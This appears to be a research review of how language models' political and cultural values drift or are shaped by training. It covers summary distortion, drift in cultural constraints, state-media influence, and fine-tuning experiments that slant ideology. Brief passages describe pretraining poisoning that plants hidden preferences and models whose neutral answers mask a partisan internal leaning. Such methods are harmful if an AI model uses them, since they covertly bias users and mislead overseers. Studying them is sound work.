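The seven researchers chose texts from countries and languages they knew well. Each text expressed clear values, which often conflicted with majority opinion in the United States. They had GPT-3 summarise the texts using two preset prompts, "TL;DR" and "Summarize for a second grader". They then read the outputs together, discussed whether the values had changed, and compared the changes with national opinion in sources such as the World Values Survey.

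| Source text | Summaries | Summaries that kept the original values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Principles of Australia's firearms law | 6 | 4 |
| Passage from Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* | 9 | 3 |
| Angela Merkel's 2015 speech on refugees | 20 | 6 |
| French government text on secularism | 12 | 1 |
| UN convention on discrimination against women | 8 | 7 |

The Australian text describes gun possession as a privilege that depends on public safety. One summary blamed the Greens for the law, and another warned of "the end of the right to self-defense" and told readers to contact their representatives. De Beauvoir's passage mocks the average Western man's wish for a woman who resists him before giving in. GPT-3 turned it into dating advice, including the claim that women are attracted to dangerous men. Merkel had based the treatment of refugees on the German constitution, but one summary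 had the speaker say, "I am in favor of limiting immigration." The researchers counted ten summaries of her speech with changed values, five that were irrelevant or made little sense, and six that were faithful. These add up to 21, but the stated total is 20, so either a count must be wrong or two categories must overlap.

They attribute the changes to an American moral outlook that GPT-3 absorbed from its training data, 93% of which was in English. The Australian example fits this explanation well. But a base model continues text and often does not follow instructions, so some outputs may be closer to online comments than to summaries. For example, one French output repeated de Beauvoir's passage and added that the text was "a call to rape". GPT-3 also distorted an American text, so a conflict with American values cannot be the only cause. It turned a speech in which Malcolm X criticised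 both parties into an attack on the Democrats as the party of slavery.

Texts from the UN and its agency UNESCO seemed more stable. The researchers suggest that joint authorship by many countries, or neutral wording, may protect the values in these texts. This result depends heavily on how one reads the outputs. One of the seven summaries they accepted for the UN convention was "The right to an abortion is a human right", although the excerpt mentions only the right to decide on the number and spacing of children. The UNESCO excerpt requires people who build and use AI to reduce its environmental impact, but several outputs instead praised AI as a tool against climate change. A reader who applied the standard used for Merkel's speech might count these as changed too.

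The study shows that GPT-3 could reverse the values of a text, but not how often it did so in general or how often current assistants distort what they summarise. The researchers chose a small number of texts that were likely to cause trouble, and they call their examples illustrative. They did not have independent readers score the outputs. OpenAI was also updating GPT-3 without documentation during the tests, so the outputs may come from several versions.

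### Within a conversation

Zheng and colleagues look for drift in how well a model follows a user's cultural constraints. Their test has 500 scenarios set in ten East and Southeast Asian regions, each in English and a local language. A language model plays the user for up to 20 turns and reveals the cultural details gradually. Each scenario has about six *anchors*, specific requirements such as a taboo or a rule for a ritual.

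To score a turn, GPT-5.5 first decides whether an anchor applies to it, unless the dataset already specifies this. It does so without seeing the tested model's answer, so the model cannot avoid a violation by ignoring the subject. GPT-5.5 then reads the answer and marks the anchor as maintained if the answer applies it or stays compatible with it, and as violated if the answer weakens, replaces or contradicts it. The maintenance rate is the share of applicable cases in which the model maintained the anchor.

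A second measure, survival, estimates the share of anchors that a model has not yet violated after r applicable turns:

S(r) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dᵣ/nᵣ)

At each applicable turn, n is the number of anchors still unbroken and d is the number the model first breaks at that turn. If the model breaks 20 of 100 anchors at the first turn and 8 of the remaining 80 at the second, survival is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%.

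CulSTAR, the method Zheng and colleagues propose, gives a model a structured memory for the user's cultural details and tools for looking up norms and taboos. It also trains the model with separate rewards for answering, checking the answer and revising it. The table compares three small models with and without CulSTAR.

| Model and language | Maintenance, original | Maintenance, CulSTAR | Five-turn survival, original | Five-turn survival, CulSTAR |
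| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, English | 66.6% | 74.0% | 30.5% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, local | 66.5% | 79.8% | 26.0% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, English | 58.4% | 75.3% | 21.9% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, local | 50.5% | 76.9% | 13.6% | 40.6% |
| SEA-LION-v4-8B, English | 64.0% | 71.4% | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| SEA-LION-v4-8B, local | 64.3% | 72.8% | 25.6% | 39.0% |

For Llama in English, adding the memory and a short round of fine-tuning raised five-turn survival by 28.2 points, out of a total gain of 31.2. The reward-based training mainly reduced outright contradictions, from 11.2% to 7.2% of applicable cases.

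These small models break many cultural constraints, but the survival figures do not show that they get worse as a conversation goes on, because survival falls even if the rate of violations is constant. For the original Qwen model in English, survival was 41.7% after three applicable turns and 30.5% after five. The model therefore broke about 25% of the remaining anchors at each of the first three turns and about 14% at each of the next two. The figures also count anchors that the model broke the first time they applied, which may show ignorance of the culture instead of drift. The falling rate doesn't rule out drift either, since the anchors that are hardest to respect will tend to break first. A better test would take only the anchors that a model respected at first and check whether it breaks them more often later.

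The judge, GPT-5.5, also overstates how often the models commit violations. In a check against human annotators, it caught 85% of the violations that people found, but its published accuracy figures imply that about four in ten of the violations it reported were false alarms. These errors distort the absolute rates more than the comparisons between models, provided that the judge makes similar errors for each model.

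A model's own political position may be much steadier over a conversation. *PoliticsBench* (2026) took eight models through four stages of role-play in 20 scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). The average shift from the first stage to the last was 0.61 points, and no model moved more than 8.5. The two results are compatible, because a model's position on immigration can stay stable even if it loses track of its user's dietary restrictions.

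### Why the numbers cannot be compared

A difference between versions can be called drift if it is larger than the noise and if the language, prompts and treatment of refusals stayed the same. For a commercial chatbot, the drift can be attributed only to the whole service, since an outsider cannot tell a new model from new hidden instructions. Comparing a text with its summary can show that a model changed the values expressed in the text, but not that the model itself changed, since it might have done the same on the day of its release. Within a conversation, violating a constraint counts as drift only if the model respected that constraint earlier.

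The results also have no common unit, and converting between them would make no sense. GPT-4o's 0.90-point difference from GPT-3.5 is a distance and direction on a political scale. The ten altered summaries of Merkel's speech are a count, and each alteration could be a slight change of emphasis or a complete reversal. Qwen's survival rate of 30.5% is a share of constraints, where a higher number means less drift, and it depends on the number of turns. A ranking of models by one of these measures need not match a ranking by another.

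Researchers could combine the designs by giving successive versions of a model the same texts to summarise, or the same long conversations. They could then see whether newer versions distort other people's values less, even if the models' own positions have not changed.

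## Tracing a leaning to state media in the training data

Comparing two versions of a model can show that its answers changed, but not which training text changed them. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to trace a leaning to the training data. They argue that governments that control their press already influence American chatbots without contacting the companies that make them, because those companies train on web text and state media supply a lot of it. They believe this influence has so far been unintentional.

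OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data secret, so no single test could trace a leaning in their models back to state media. The researchers therefore combined six studies, five about China and one about 37 other countries. Some of the studies used open data and open models, which let the researchers inspect or change the training text, while the rest were limited to questioning commercial models.

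### State text in an open corpus

In the first study, the researchers looked for Chinese state text in CulturaX, an open training corpus built from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. They had two collections of what they call "state-coordinated media". One contains 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had identified as probably following a central government script. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

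They compared these articles with the 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, scoring each pair from 0 to 1 by how many five-word sequences the two texts shared. They counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. To check this cut-off, two research assistants read pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of these pairs involved copying, either from one text to the other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

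About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, matched. Among documents that named particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. For documents about soccer and the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

Most matched documents share some passages with the state text rather than reprinting a whole article, and only 12% came from a known Chinese government or news site. The sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. The researchers think these matches occur mainly because official phrasing has spread across the Chinese internet. A company that blocked state newspapers to remove this text would therefore miss most of it.

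Waight and colleagues also report that the matched documents outnumber those from Chinese-language Wikipedia by 41 to 1. This comparison counts state text wherever it appears but counts Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1.

State media can make up a much larger share of the web in smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collects 118 million articles from state media, puts the share at 17.8% for Uyghur. That figure counts whole outlets rather than scripted passages, so it is not directly comparable to the 1.64%.

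### Official phrases that commercial models can complete

Commercial developers may not have trained on CulturaX, or may have filtered it first, so the second study tested whether their models had memorised official wording. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated documents from other Chinese web pages, and a similar number typical of the other pages. They gave each model the first ten words and compared its ending with the real one. A phrase counted as memorised if fewer than 40% of the characters needed changing to match.

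Three OpenAI models and two Claude 3 models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, which was at least as high as their rates for the ordinary phrases. A stricter cut-off of 20% roughly halved the rates.

To test whether official slogans were simply easy to predict, the researchers counted the different endings that followed each phrase's opening in a sample of CulturaX. Only one ending appeared for 44% of the ordinary phrases, many of which were website disclaimers, compared with 6% of the state phrases, so the state phrases were harder to guess.

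This is good evidence that the models' training data contained official wording. The wording did not necessarily come from state media, since a critical article can quote a slogan too. The rates are a poor guide to how much state text the data contained, because the researchers deliberately chose the phrases that a model would be most likely to memorise.

### Further pretraining on scripted news

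To find out whether such text can change a model's answers, the researchers trained a model themselves. They chose Llama 2 13B, a small open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and continued the pretraining of separate copies on three sets of Chinese text:

- news articles that followed a government script
- unscripted articles from the same pool of newspapers, similar in topic, year and length
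- ordinary web pages from CulturaX of similar length, without any that resembled state text

The researchers trained each copy on 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), saving a checkpoint every 6,400. They then fine-tuned every checkpoint, and the original Llama, on the same 6,706 instructions and answers, mostly in English. For each of 144 questions about China, GPT-4o compared the checkpoint's answer with the original model's and picked the more favourable one.

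After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favourable answer in nearly 80% of the comparisons in Chinese. The other two sets of text also made the answers more favourable, but by less. The table paraphrases how the models, after training on all 64,000 examples, answered when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy.

| Further pretraining | Answer |
| --- | --- |
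| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes, under a government led by the Communist Party |
| Unscripted news | No, it is a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy |

The gap between scripted and unscripted news is the most informative result, because both kinds of article came from state-controlled newspapers. But the articles were matched only loosely by topic, in categories as broad as "local politics", so differences in subject could explain some of the gap.

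The 80% figure measures how often the answers were more favourable, not by how much. GPT-4o had to choose the more favourable answer each time, so a slightly warmer phrase counted as much as a reversed conclusion. When GPT-4o judged each answer separately, scripted news again had the largest effect.

Training on scripted news also changed answers in other languages. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese, and weaker in Korean. English answers became somewhat more favourable too. Answers about other countries changed much less. The researchers got similar results with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer but smaller model.

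The experiment shows that scripted news can cause a pro-government leaning, but the effect is probably smaller in a commercial model. Llama was trained on the news at the very end of its pretraining, and the last text in training tends to influence a model most. In a commercial model's training data, state text is mixed in with a vast amount of other material.

### Asking the same model in Chinese and in English

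If state text also influences commercial models, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese, because a model's answers in a language depend most on training text in that language. In the fourth study, each model answered the same questions in both languages. As in Mendès France's test of Mistral Medium, the company's general leaning therefore cannot explain a gap between the two sets of answers.

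The researchers first tested GPT-3.5, in November 2023. They translated the answers so that both answers in each pair were in the same language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable one without knowing which had originally been in Chinese. On 70 questions about China, they picked the Chinese answer 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions about other countries, they picked it 52.8% of the time, close to chance, though on many individual questions about other countries they clearly favoured one side.

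Language models acting as judges rated the Chinese-language answer about China as more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese. Correcting the judges' verdicts with a sample of human labels barely changed the results.

The fifth study repeated the test with real users' questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. It used 822 from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models were again more favourable in Chinese. The researchers estimate that only 1.7% of WildChat's Chinese-language conversations open with a request about Chinese politics. Nearly half of those in their sample asked for a piece of writing, such as a school essay.

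The judges in these tests chose the answer that reflected better on China, not the more accurate one. A favourable answer can be true, and the English answer could be the distorted one, for instance if it leaves out a real achievement. In the Llama experiment, the copy trained on ordinary web pages made a plainly false claim when it described China's local elections as multi-party. Osmonbekov (2026) presented the study in *Fortune* as evidence that American models may not be "entirely immune" from Beijing's censorship, but the study measured how favourable the answers were, not censorship.

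The gap between languages may have causes other than state media. People who write in Chinese may think better of China's government than people who write in English, even where no official tells them what to write. The model may also treat the language as a clue about the user, as Ozerov's audit suggested.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study tested whether the pattern holds outside China. The researchers chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so that one government's media could plausibly dominate the text in that language. They asked four models roughly 134 questions per country, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, compiled by the campaign group Reporters Without Borders.

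In countries with the least press freedom, such as Turkmenistan and Vietnam, answers tended to be more favourable to the country in its own language than in English. In countries with the most press freedom, answers differed little between the two languages or were less favourable in the national language. The pattern was much weaker for questions about individual leaders, especially with the Claude models, which often avoid judging political figures.

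To check whether the models are more flattering in some languages whatever the subject, the researchers asked about the United States and China in each of the 37 languages. The link with press freedom generally disappeared. The main result held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the language of comparison, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese.

The result is still a correlation across 37 countries, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge. Countries with little press freedom may also differ from the others in wealth, how much people write online and how well the models handle their languages. The researchers did not search the training data in those languages for state text, as they had for Chinese. The comparison shows that China is not a special case, but it adds little direct evidence that state media are the cause.

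### The same tests on newer models

The original audits, run between November 2023 and February 2025, tested models that are now old. For the article's publication in May 2026, the researchers repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All the newer models were still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language was −0.89. This is a strong tendency for answers to be more favourable where the press is less free, but the correlation does not measure how large the differences in the answers are.

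The newer models also completed far more of the state phrases, though part of that increase may come from changes in the test. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, the researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment and let them write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. The researchers also now look for the expected ending anywhere in the output, so a longer output has more chances to match. Comparing state phrases with ordinary ones in the same model avoids this problem, and the newer models still completed the state phrases at least as often as the ordinary ones.

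This update did not include the Llama experiment, so the only direct evidence that state text causes the leaning still comes from small models released in 2023 and 2024.

### State media or the developer's choices

The main rival explanation is that the leaning comes from what developers do after pretraining. Chinese companies have a legal reason to intervene, since *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the Asia research institute CEIAS, notes that China's AI regulations require political alignment. Buyl and colleagues also found differences between companies in the same country. Waight and colleagues' own results suggest that the developer matters. When they compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o in the same language, DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China on 99% of the questions. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to answer that way or trained it on more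 Chinese text, and this comparison cannot separate the two.

Deliberate tuning does not explain the rest of the results well. OpenAI and Anthropic have no obvious reason to make their models more favorable to China's government in Chinese, or to Turkmenistan's government in Turkmen. In the Llama experiment, all the copies were fine-tuned the same way, so the differences between them must come from the text they were trained on beforehand.

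A test on childhood vaccination also supports the view that training text shapes models' answers. Developers are unlikely to have tuned answers on this subject by country. The researchers asked three models, in each country's main language, at what age children should receive particular vaccine doses. The models most often gave the American schedule. But among countries whose schedule differs from the American one, the models were more likely to give the correct national answer if most speakers of the language live in that country. Here, the influence of a public institution made the answers more accurate.

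An unintended effect of the developer's choices is harder to rule out. If a company trained its model to be careful about politics using mostly English examples, the leanings from pretraining would survive better in other languages. The gap between languages would then depend on both the state text and the company's neglect of those languages. In the Llama experiment, translating the fine-tuning examples into Chinese weakened the effect of the earlier training, which fits this account.

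Together, the six studies make it likely that state media contributes to the leaning in commercial models, but they cannot show how much of the leaning comes from state media rather than from other Chinese writing or later training. Measuring that would require training a large model twice, with and without the state text, and treating both versions identically afterwards. Waight and colleagues say this would cost too much.

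### Whether the leaning counts as imprinting

Ideological imprinting, in the working definition, requires a known source, an effect on the model's leaning, and persistence. In the Llama experiment, the researchers chose the source and measured the effect. The leaning also remained after a short round of fine-tuning on general instructions, which is some evidence of persistence. But the test was weak because it used few examples, mostly in English, and the Chinese version did weaken the effect. The researchers did not try preference optimisation or further training on opposing political material.

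The evidence from the commercial models has the opposite strengths. Their answers come after the company's full training, so whatever causes the gap between languages has survived a much harder test than Llama's. But the source of the gap is inferred. The results from newer models do not change this, because those models probably learned from much of the same web text. The same leaning could arise separately in each one without any model having kept it through further training.

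## Experiments that change a model's values by training

The surest way to test whether training material causes a leaning is to train copies of one model in the same way on different material. If the copies' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the material must be the cause. Waight and colleagues did this with state media during pretraining. Most other experiments vary the material at a later stage, because fine-tuning a model on a few hundred answers costs far less than pretraining one.

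These experiments establish the source of a model's leaning, which can only be inferred from audits of finished chatbots. Only some of the experiments also test whether the leaning lasts.

### Watching values change during fine-tuning

Bhatia and colleagues followed four base models through fine-tuning: Llama-3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen-3 with 4 and 8 billion. They took 550 questions from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts from people in 75 countries. The questions cover 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty, with 50 questions on each.

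A model's value on topic T, the average probabilities that its answers support, oppose or stay neutral on it, consists of three numbers that add up to one. If v(T, s) is the number for stance s, the two measures of drift between an earlier and a later checkpoint are:

drift magnitude = v(T, s) at the later checkpoint − v(T, s) at the earlier checkpoint

drift time = training steps until v(T, s) nearly reaches its highest or lowest point / all training steps between the checkpoints

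"Nearly" means within the 95% confidence interval of that extreme. Suppose a model's neutral probability on immigration is 0.30 before fine-tuning and 0.68 after 6,000 steps, and the probability enters the interval at step 540. The drift magnitude is 0.38 and the drift time is 540/6,000, or 0.09.

The starting and final probabilities in this example are invented, but 0.38 and 0.09 are the real results for the smaller Llama model after training on WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations. That run had about 6,000 steps, and the researchers saved a checkpoint every 500. A drift time of 0.09 therefore corresponds roughly to the first checkpoint, and the shift may have happened even sooner.

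They also trained the same base model on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions that an older OpenAI model generated and answered. This time the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by only 0.01, while the probability of support rose by 0.15. The difference matches the training data, since GPT-4o classified 72.3% of a sample of relevant WildChat conversations as neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples as supportive.

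Neither dataset was meant to teach a political view. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples the researchers examined more closely, 62% resembled refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. Much of the neutrality that the Llama model learned therefore came from GPT-3.5's refusals to take sides in those conversations. Alpaca's effect is hard to place on a political scale because "support" means support for whatever the topic is. The topics include both abortion and the death penalty, so a model that simply became more agreeable would score higher on both.

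### Preference data with and without a difference in values

Bhatia and colleagues then continued training with two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared PPO, which uses a separate model to score answers, with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and SimPO, which do not. They describe the resulting drift as minimal, and with UltraFeedback no stance on abortion moved by more than 0.13. But SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and for immigration by 0.18. Both shifts are larger than the 0.15 that Alpaca produced on immigration, so "minimal" understates the drift on these topics.

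To find out whether the methods or the data limited the drift, they built a dataset of 9,453 prompts with a deliberately wide gap in values. For each prompt, a larger Qwen model wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version of the dataset the supporting answer was preferred, and in the other the labels were reversed. The table shows how much the probability of the preferred stance on immigration changed in the smaller Llama model.

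| Method | After WildChat, support preferred | After WildChat, opposition preferred | After Alpaca, support preferred | After Alpaca, opposition preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| DPO | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| SimPO | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.06 | −0.02 |

When the paired answers differed clearly, DPO could almost replace what the model had learned in fine-tuning. On abortion, it moved the WildChat-trained model 0.84 towards support or 0.90 towards opposition, depending on which answers were labelled as preferred.

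Bhatia and colleagues conclude that PPO largely preserves the values a model learned in fine-tuning, because it penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. When they weakened the penalty, the model drifted more. The conclusion fits the model trained on WildChat, but PPO moved the one trained on Alpaca by 0.37 towards opposing immigration. The Alpaca figures may be unreliable, since the paper prints identical drift magnitudes for Llama and Qwen on every topic, and at least one set is presumably a copying error.

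Some of DPO's larger effect may also come from its learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each update. The researchers followed common practice for each method, which made DPO's learning rate 20 times that of PPO and SimPO.

### Openly political answers on one topic

WildChat and Alpaca cover many subjects, but other researchers have trained models on a single subject to see whether a political leaning spreads to others. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, had GPT-4 write left-leaning and right-leaning answers to about 6,000 questions on six topics. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on up to about 1,000 answers from one side of one topic, after removing questions that touched on the other topics.

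A model's score was its share of right-leaning answers minus its share of left-leaning ones. On science, the original GPT-3.5 gave 56.5% left-leaning and 4.8% right-leaning answers, for a score of −0.52. It was then trained on right-leaning answers about race, in data that was not supposed to include anything about science. Afterward, its answers on science were 6.0% left-leaning and 40.5% right-leaning, for a score of about +0.35.

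Small amounts of data were often enough to shift the model. Llama-2 scored close to −1 on economics and race after training on 100 left-leaning answers about gender. Training on 100 right-leaning answers also had a large effect on these two topics, but almost none on immigration. The model still shifted substantially when 1,000 political examples were mixed with all 52,000 from Alpaca.

These scores may exaggerate the change that an ordinary user would notice. The published template for generating answers includes an instruction to give a response that "reflects a distinct political ideology", so a model that would normally stay neutral has to pick a side, and the score measures which side it picks.

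### Dry economics and country music

Graham and colleagues asked whether the training data need to be openly political. The 200 economics answers they used for training are in dry academic prose, and the instructions for writing them forbade any mention of parties, politicians or culture-war topics. The right-leaning answers stress the costs of regulation and high taxes, for instance, while the left-leaning ones stress market failures and inequality. OpenAI's moderation check accepted all the datasets.

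After fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on one of these sets, the researchers asked it about other subjects. A GPT-4.1 judge scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left), and they calculated the shift for each question:

shift = average score after fine-tuning − average score before fine-tuning

They then averaged the shifts within categories such as criminal justice, health and cultural taste. *Breadth* is the range of categories in which the average shift reliably differs from zero. In all ten ideological categories, the right-leaning data moved the model right and the left-leaning data moved it left, by an average of 0.20 in each case. Answers about food and shopping moved in the same directions, but answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly moved.

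*Amplification* measures how much of a shift requires training. As a few-shot baseline, Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples into the original model's prompt and told it to keep the same perspective and values on all topics. Amplification is the fine-tuned model's shift minus the baseline's shift. On criminal justice, right-leaning fine-tuning produced a shift of −0.31, while right-leaning examples in the prompt produced +0.11, so the amplification was −0.42.

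Amplification was much stronger for the right-leaning data (about −0.19, averaged over the ten categories) than for the left-leaning data (about +0.04). Five left-leaning examples in a prompt produced most of the shift that training on 200 did. GPT-4.1 already leaned slightly left, which may have made it easier for a prompt to move it further left. On new economics questions, prompting produced most of the shift in both directions.

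The balanced economics answers are a control, because they show what fine-tuning on economics does without an intended slant. The table compares the three sets on several tests. In the forced-choice test, the model picks one of two answers, and the researchers averaged the results over both orders. The OpinionQA figure is the model's similarity to Democrats minus its similarity to Republicans.

| Test | Original model | Right-leaning data | Balanced data | Left-leaning data |
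| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shift in judged lean, GPT-4.1 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| Left-leaning choices, GPT-4.1 | 70% | 42% | 59% | 86% |
| OpinionQA, GPT-4.1 | 0.047 | 0.008 | 0.034 | 0.072 |
| Political Compass economic score, GPT-4.1 | −8.38 | −4.00 | −3.50 | −10.00 |
| Shift in judged lean, Gemma-3 12B | 0 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.09 |

The balanced data moved the model to the right on every test. It caused a larger rightward shift than the right-leaning data did on the Political Compass and in Google's smaller Gemma-3 model. Part of the rightward shift therefore seems to come from training on this kind of economics writing, whatever its slant. Graham and colleagues suggest that "balanced" economics may be to the right of GPT-4.1. If so, it is fairer to measure the shifts from the balanced model. The judged shifts are then −0.15 for the right-leaning data and +0.25 for the left-leaning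 data.

The balanced model is also a useful control for extreme answers. The researchers tested the models on 85 prompts designed to draw out far-right views and scored the answers from 0 (no extreme content) to 1 (fully extreme). In their more thorough run, the original model scored 0.14 and the model trained on right-leaning economics scored 0.40, but the balanced model also scored higher than the original, at 0.29. Fine-tuning on almost anything can weaken a model's safety training, which probably accounts for some of the increase.

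Training on musical tastes also shifted GPT-4.1's judged lean. In one pair of datasets, the answers to 100 casual questions about music favor country in one set and a mix of pop, indie and hip-hop in the other. On average, the country set moved the model's lean 0.22 to the right, and the other set moved it 0.15 to the left. A second pair contrasts a snobbish love of classical music with an openness to everything. The classical set moved the model left on some topics and right on others, with almost no average effect.

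In the other experiment, training on 50 answers in the style of a human resources consultant moved the model left about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics data did. The researchers chose this example because a company might plausibly train a model on such material. But the answers cover pronouns and differences in promotion between men and women, which are political subjects in the United States, so they are less innocuous than the economics data.

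Language models wrote all of these answers, so the effect might depend on some quirk of machine-written text. To test this, Graham and colleagues also used question-and-answer pages from American think tanks. Training on these pages moved the model 0.07 to the right or 0.11 to the left. The effect therefore does not require machine-written text, although these pages are openly political and cover several subjects.

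### Why a leaning spreads

Graham and colleagues think that the model infers what kind of person would give the training answers and then answers other questions as that person would. In ordinary text, views on tax correlate with views on policing, and in the United States even musical taste has political associations. Six language models labelled the music answers without seeing the intended labels, and when they chose a side, they usually agreed with the researchers. This shows that language models associate country music with the right, as the explanation requires.

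In questions about physical directions, the models chose right over left, or starboard over port, 47% of the time. This rose to 54% after right-leaning training and fell to 42% after left-leaning training. A person's political views would hardly affect such choices, so associations between words probably explain part of the spread. Another proposed explanation is that the same neurons influence answers on many political topics.

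Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, also used narrow training, teaching models to favour particular sports teams. The models' answers to many political questions changed, but not in a clear partisan direction. One possible explanation is that the training examples all gave firm opinions, so the models learned to state opinions where they had previously declined. Such learning could also explain some of the changes in the other experiments, but not why opposite datasets moved a model in opposite directions.

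Even training with no opinions in it can change a model's scores on political tests. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found this effect after fine-tuning on ordinary language tasks, including summarisation and classification. An experiment that only compares the original model with one trained on a slanted dataset therefore cannot show that the slant caused the shift. Researchers also need results from a dataset with the opposite slant, a balanced one, or preferably both.

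### Why fine-tuning can matter more than later stages

Training on 200 answers can shift GPT-4.1, but tens of thousands of preference pairs changed Bhatia and colleagues' models only slightly. The most likely explanation is that the two answers in a standard preference pair differ little in the values they express, whereas every answer in the right-leaning economics set pushes the model in the same direction.

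A newer experiment supports this explanation. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one end of each of Hofstede's six dimensions, such as individualism over collectivism. Each question described an everyday decision and offered two actions, one for each end. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, and preference methods on the first two. All the methods moved the models' default answers towards the chosen end, including preference optimisation with consistently one-sided labels.

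The shift also appeared on questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training. With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the favoured action on nearly all new questions early in the first pass through the data. This happened for both ends of all six dimensions, even where the original model had leaned the other way.

These results also count against a sensitive period for imprinting. OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4.1 when Graham and colleagues shifted it with 200 examples. A finished model can evidently still be influenced, though perhaps less easily than a base model.

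Pretraining may also set more of a model's values than Bhatia and colleagues' results suggest. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared the policy stances in training documents with those of models and found an average correlation of 0.88. For the open OLMo 3 models, the correlation between the model's stances and those in the data from each training stage was already 0.91 for the base model, then 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.93 after DPO.

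This does not contradict the rapid drift during fine-tuning, because a correlation measures whether a model leans further to one side on the same issues as its data does. If fine-tuning made a model more neutral by the same amount on every issue, its probability of giving a neutral answer would jump but the correlation would stay the same. The correlations also cannot show which training stage caused the leaning, because the datasets for different stages may favour the same positions.

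### What survives further training

Bhatia and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on persistence, because they trained the same models in two stages and measured their values after each. Most of what the models learned in the first stage survived training on ordinary preference data, with exceptions on climate change and immigration. It often did not survive DPO on paired responses with a wide gap in values. A leaning can therefore last through a lot of largely unrelated training and still weaken quickly under training against it.

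Dierking and colleagues also tested whether a trained leaning persists through further training. Their one-sided training had also made the models worse at taking the opposite side when told to. For example, a model trained towards individualism might choose the individualist action even when the prompt asked for the collectivist one. In most of these cases, the model also failed to identify which action was collectivist. The researchers then trained the models to match actions to values, without training them to prefer either value. The models regained much of their ability to follow instructions, but their default answers mostly kept the leaning from the one-sided training.

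A model's individualist leaning and its loss of flexibility can come from the same training but respond differently to later training. Someone who tested only whether the repaired model could argue for collectivism might conclude that the earlier training no longer had any effect, even though a user who asked for advice without mentioning values would still get mostly individualist answers.

Leanings from pretraining can also persist through later training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted preferences, such as for one printer brand over another, in 0.1% of small models' pretraining data and still measured an effect after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. In the state-media experiment by Waight and colleagues, the leaning survived a short round of fine-tuning on general instructions. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, found that alignment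 training made Llama 3.1 8B's output neutral but left a partisan pattern in its hidden states, so a neutral answer does not prove that a leaning is gone.

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Graham and colleagues continued training their models after the slanted data. Graham and colleagues ran the closest test, mixing 200 general questions and answers, on subjects such as programming, with the 200 economics ones. The left-leaning shift fell by about half, to 0.10, and remained reliable in all ten categories. The right-leaning shift almost disappeared; it averaged −0.02 and was reliable in only two.

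Mixing general questions into the slanted data tests whether a leaning still forms when those data are diluted. Testing whether the leaning lasts would require training the shifted model on the general questions afterwards. The results so far show that narrow data can produce a broad political leaning, but not that the leaning is durable enough to count as an imprint.

### Small models, model judges and American politics

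When researchers fully controlled the training, most of the models had 3 to 12 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 is closer to what people use, but Graham and colleagues trained it through OpenAI's service, which hides the details of training. They also report only one training run per dataset, so their error margins reflect the choice of questions, not how much the result would vary if they trained the model again. Chen and colleagues found that larger models shifted more than smaller ones, but they compared only four models, from different companies and generations.

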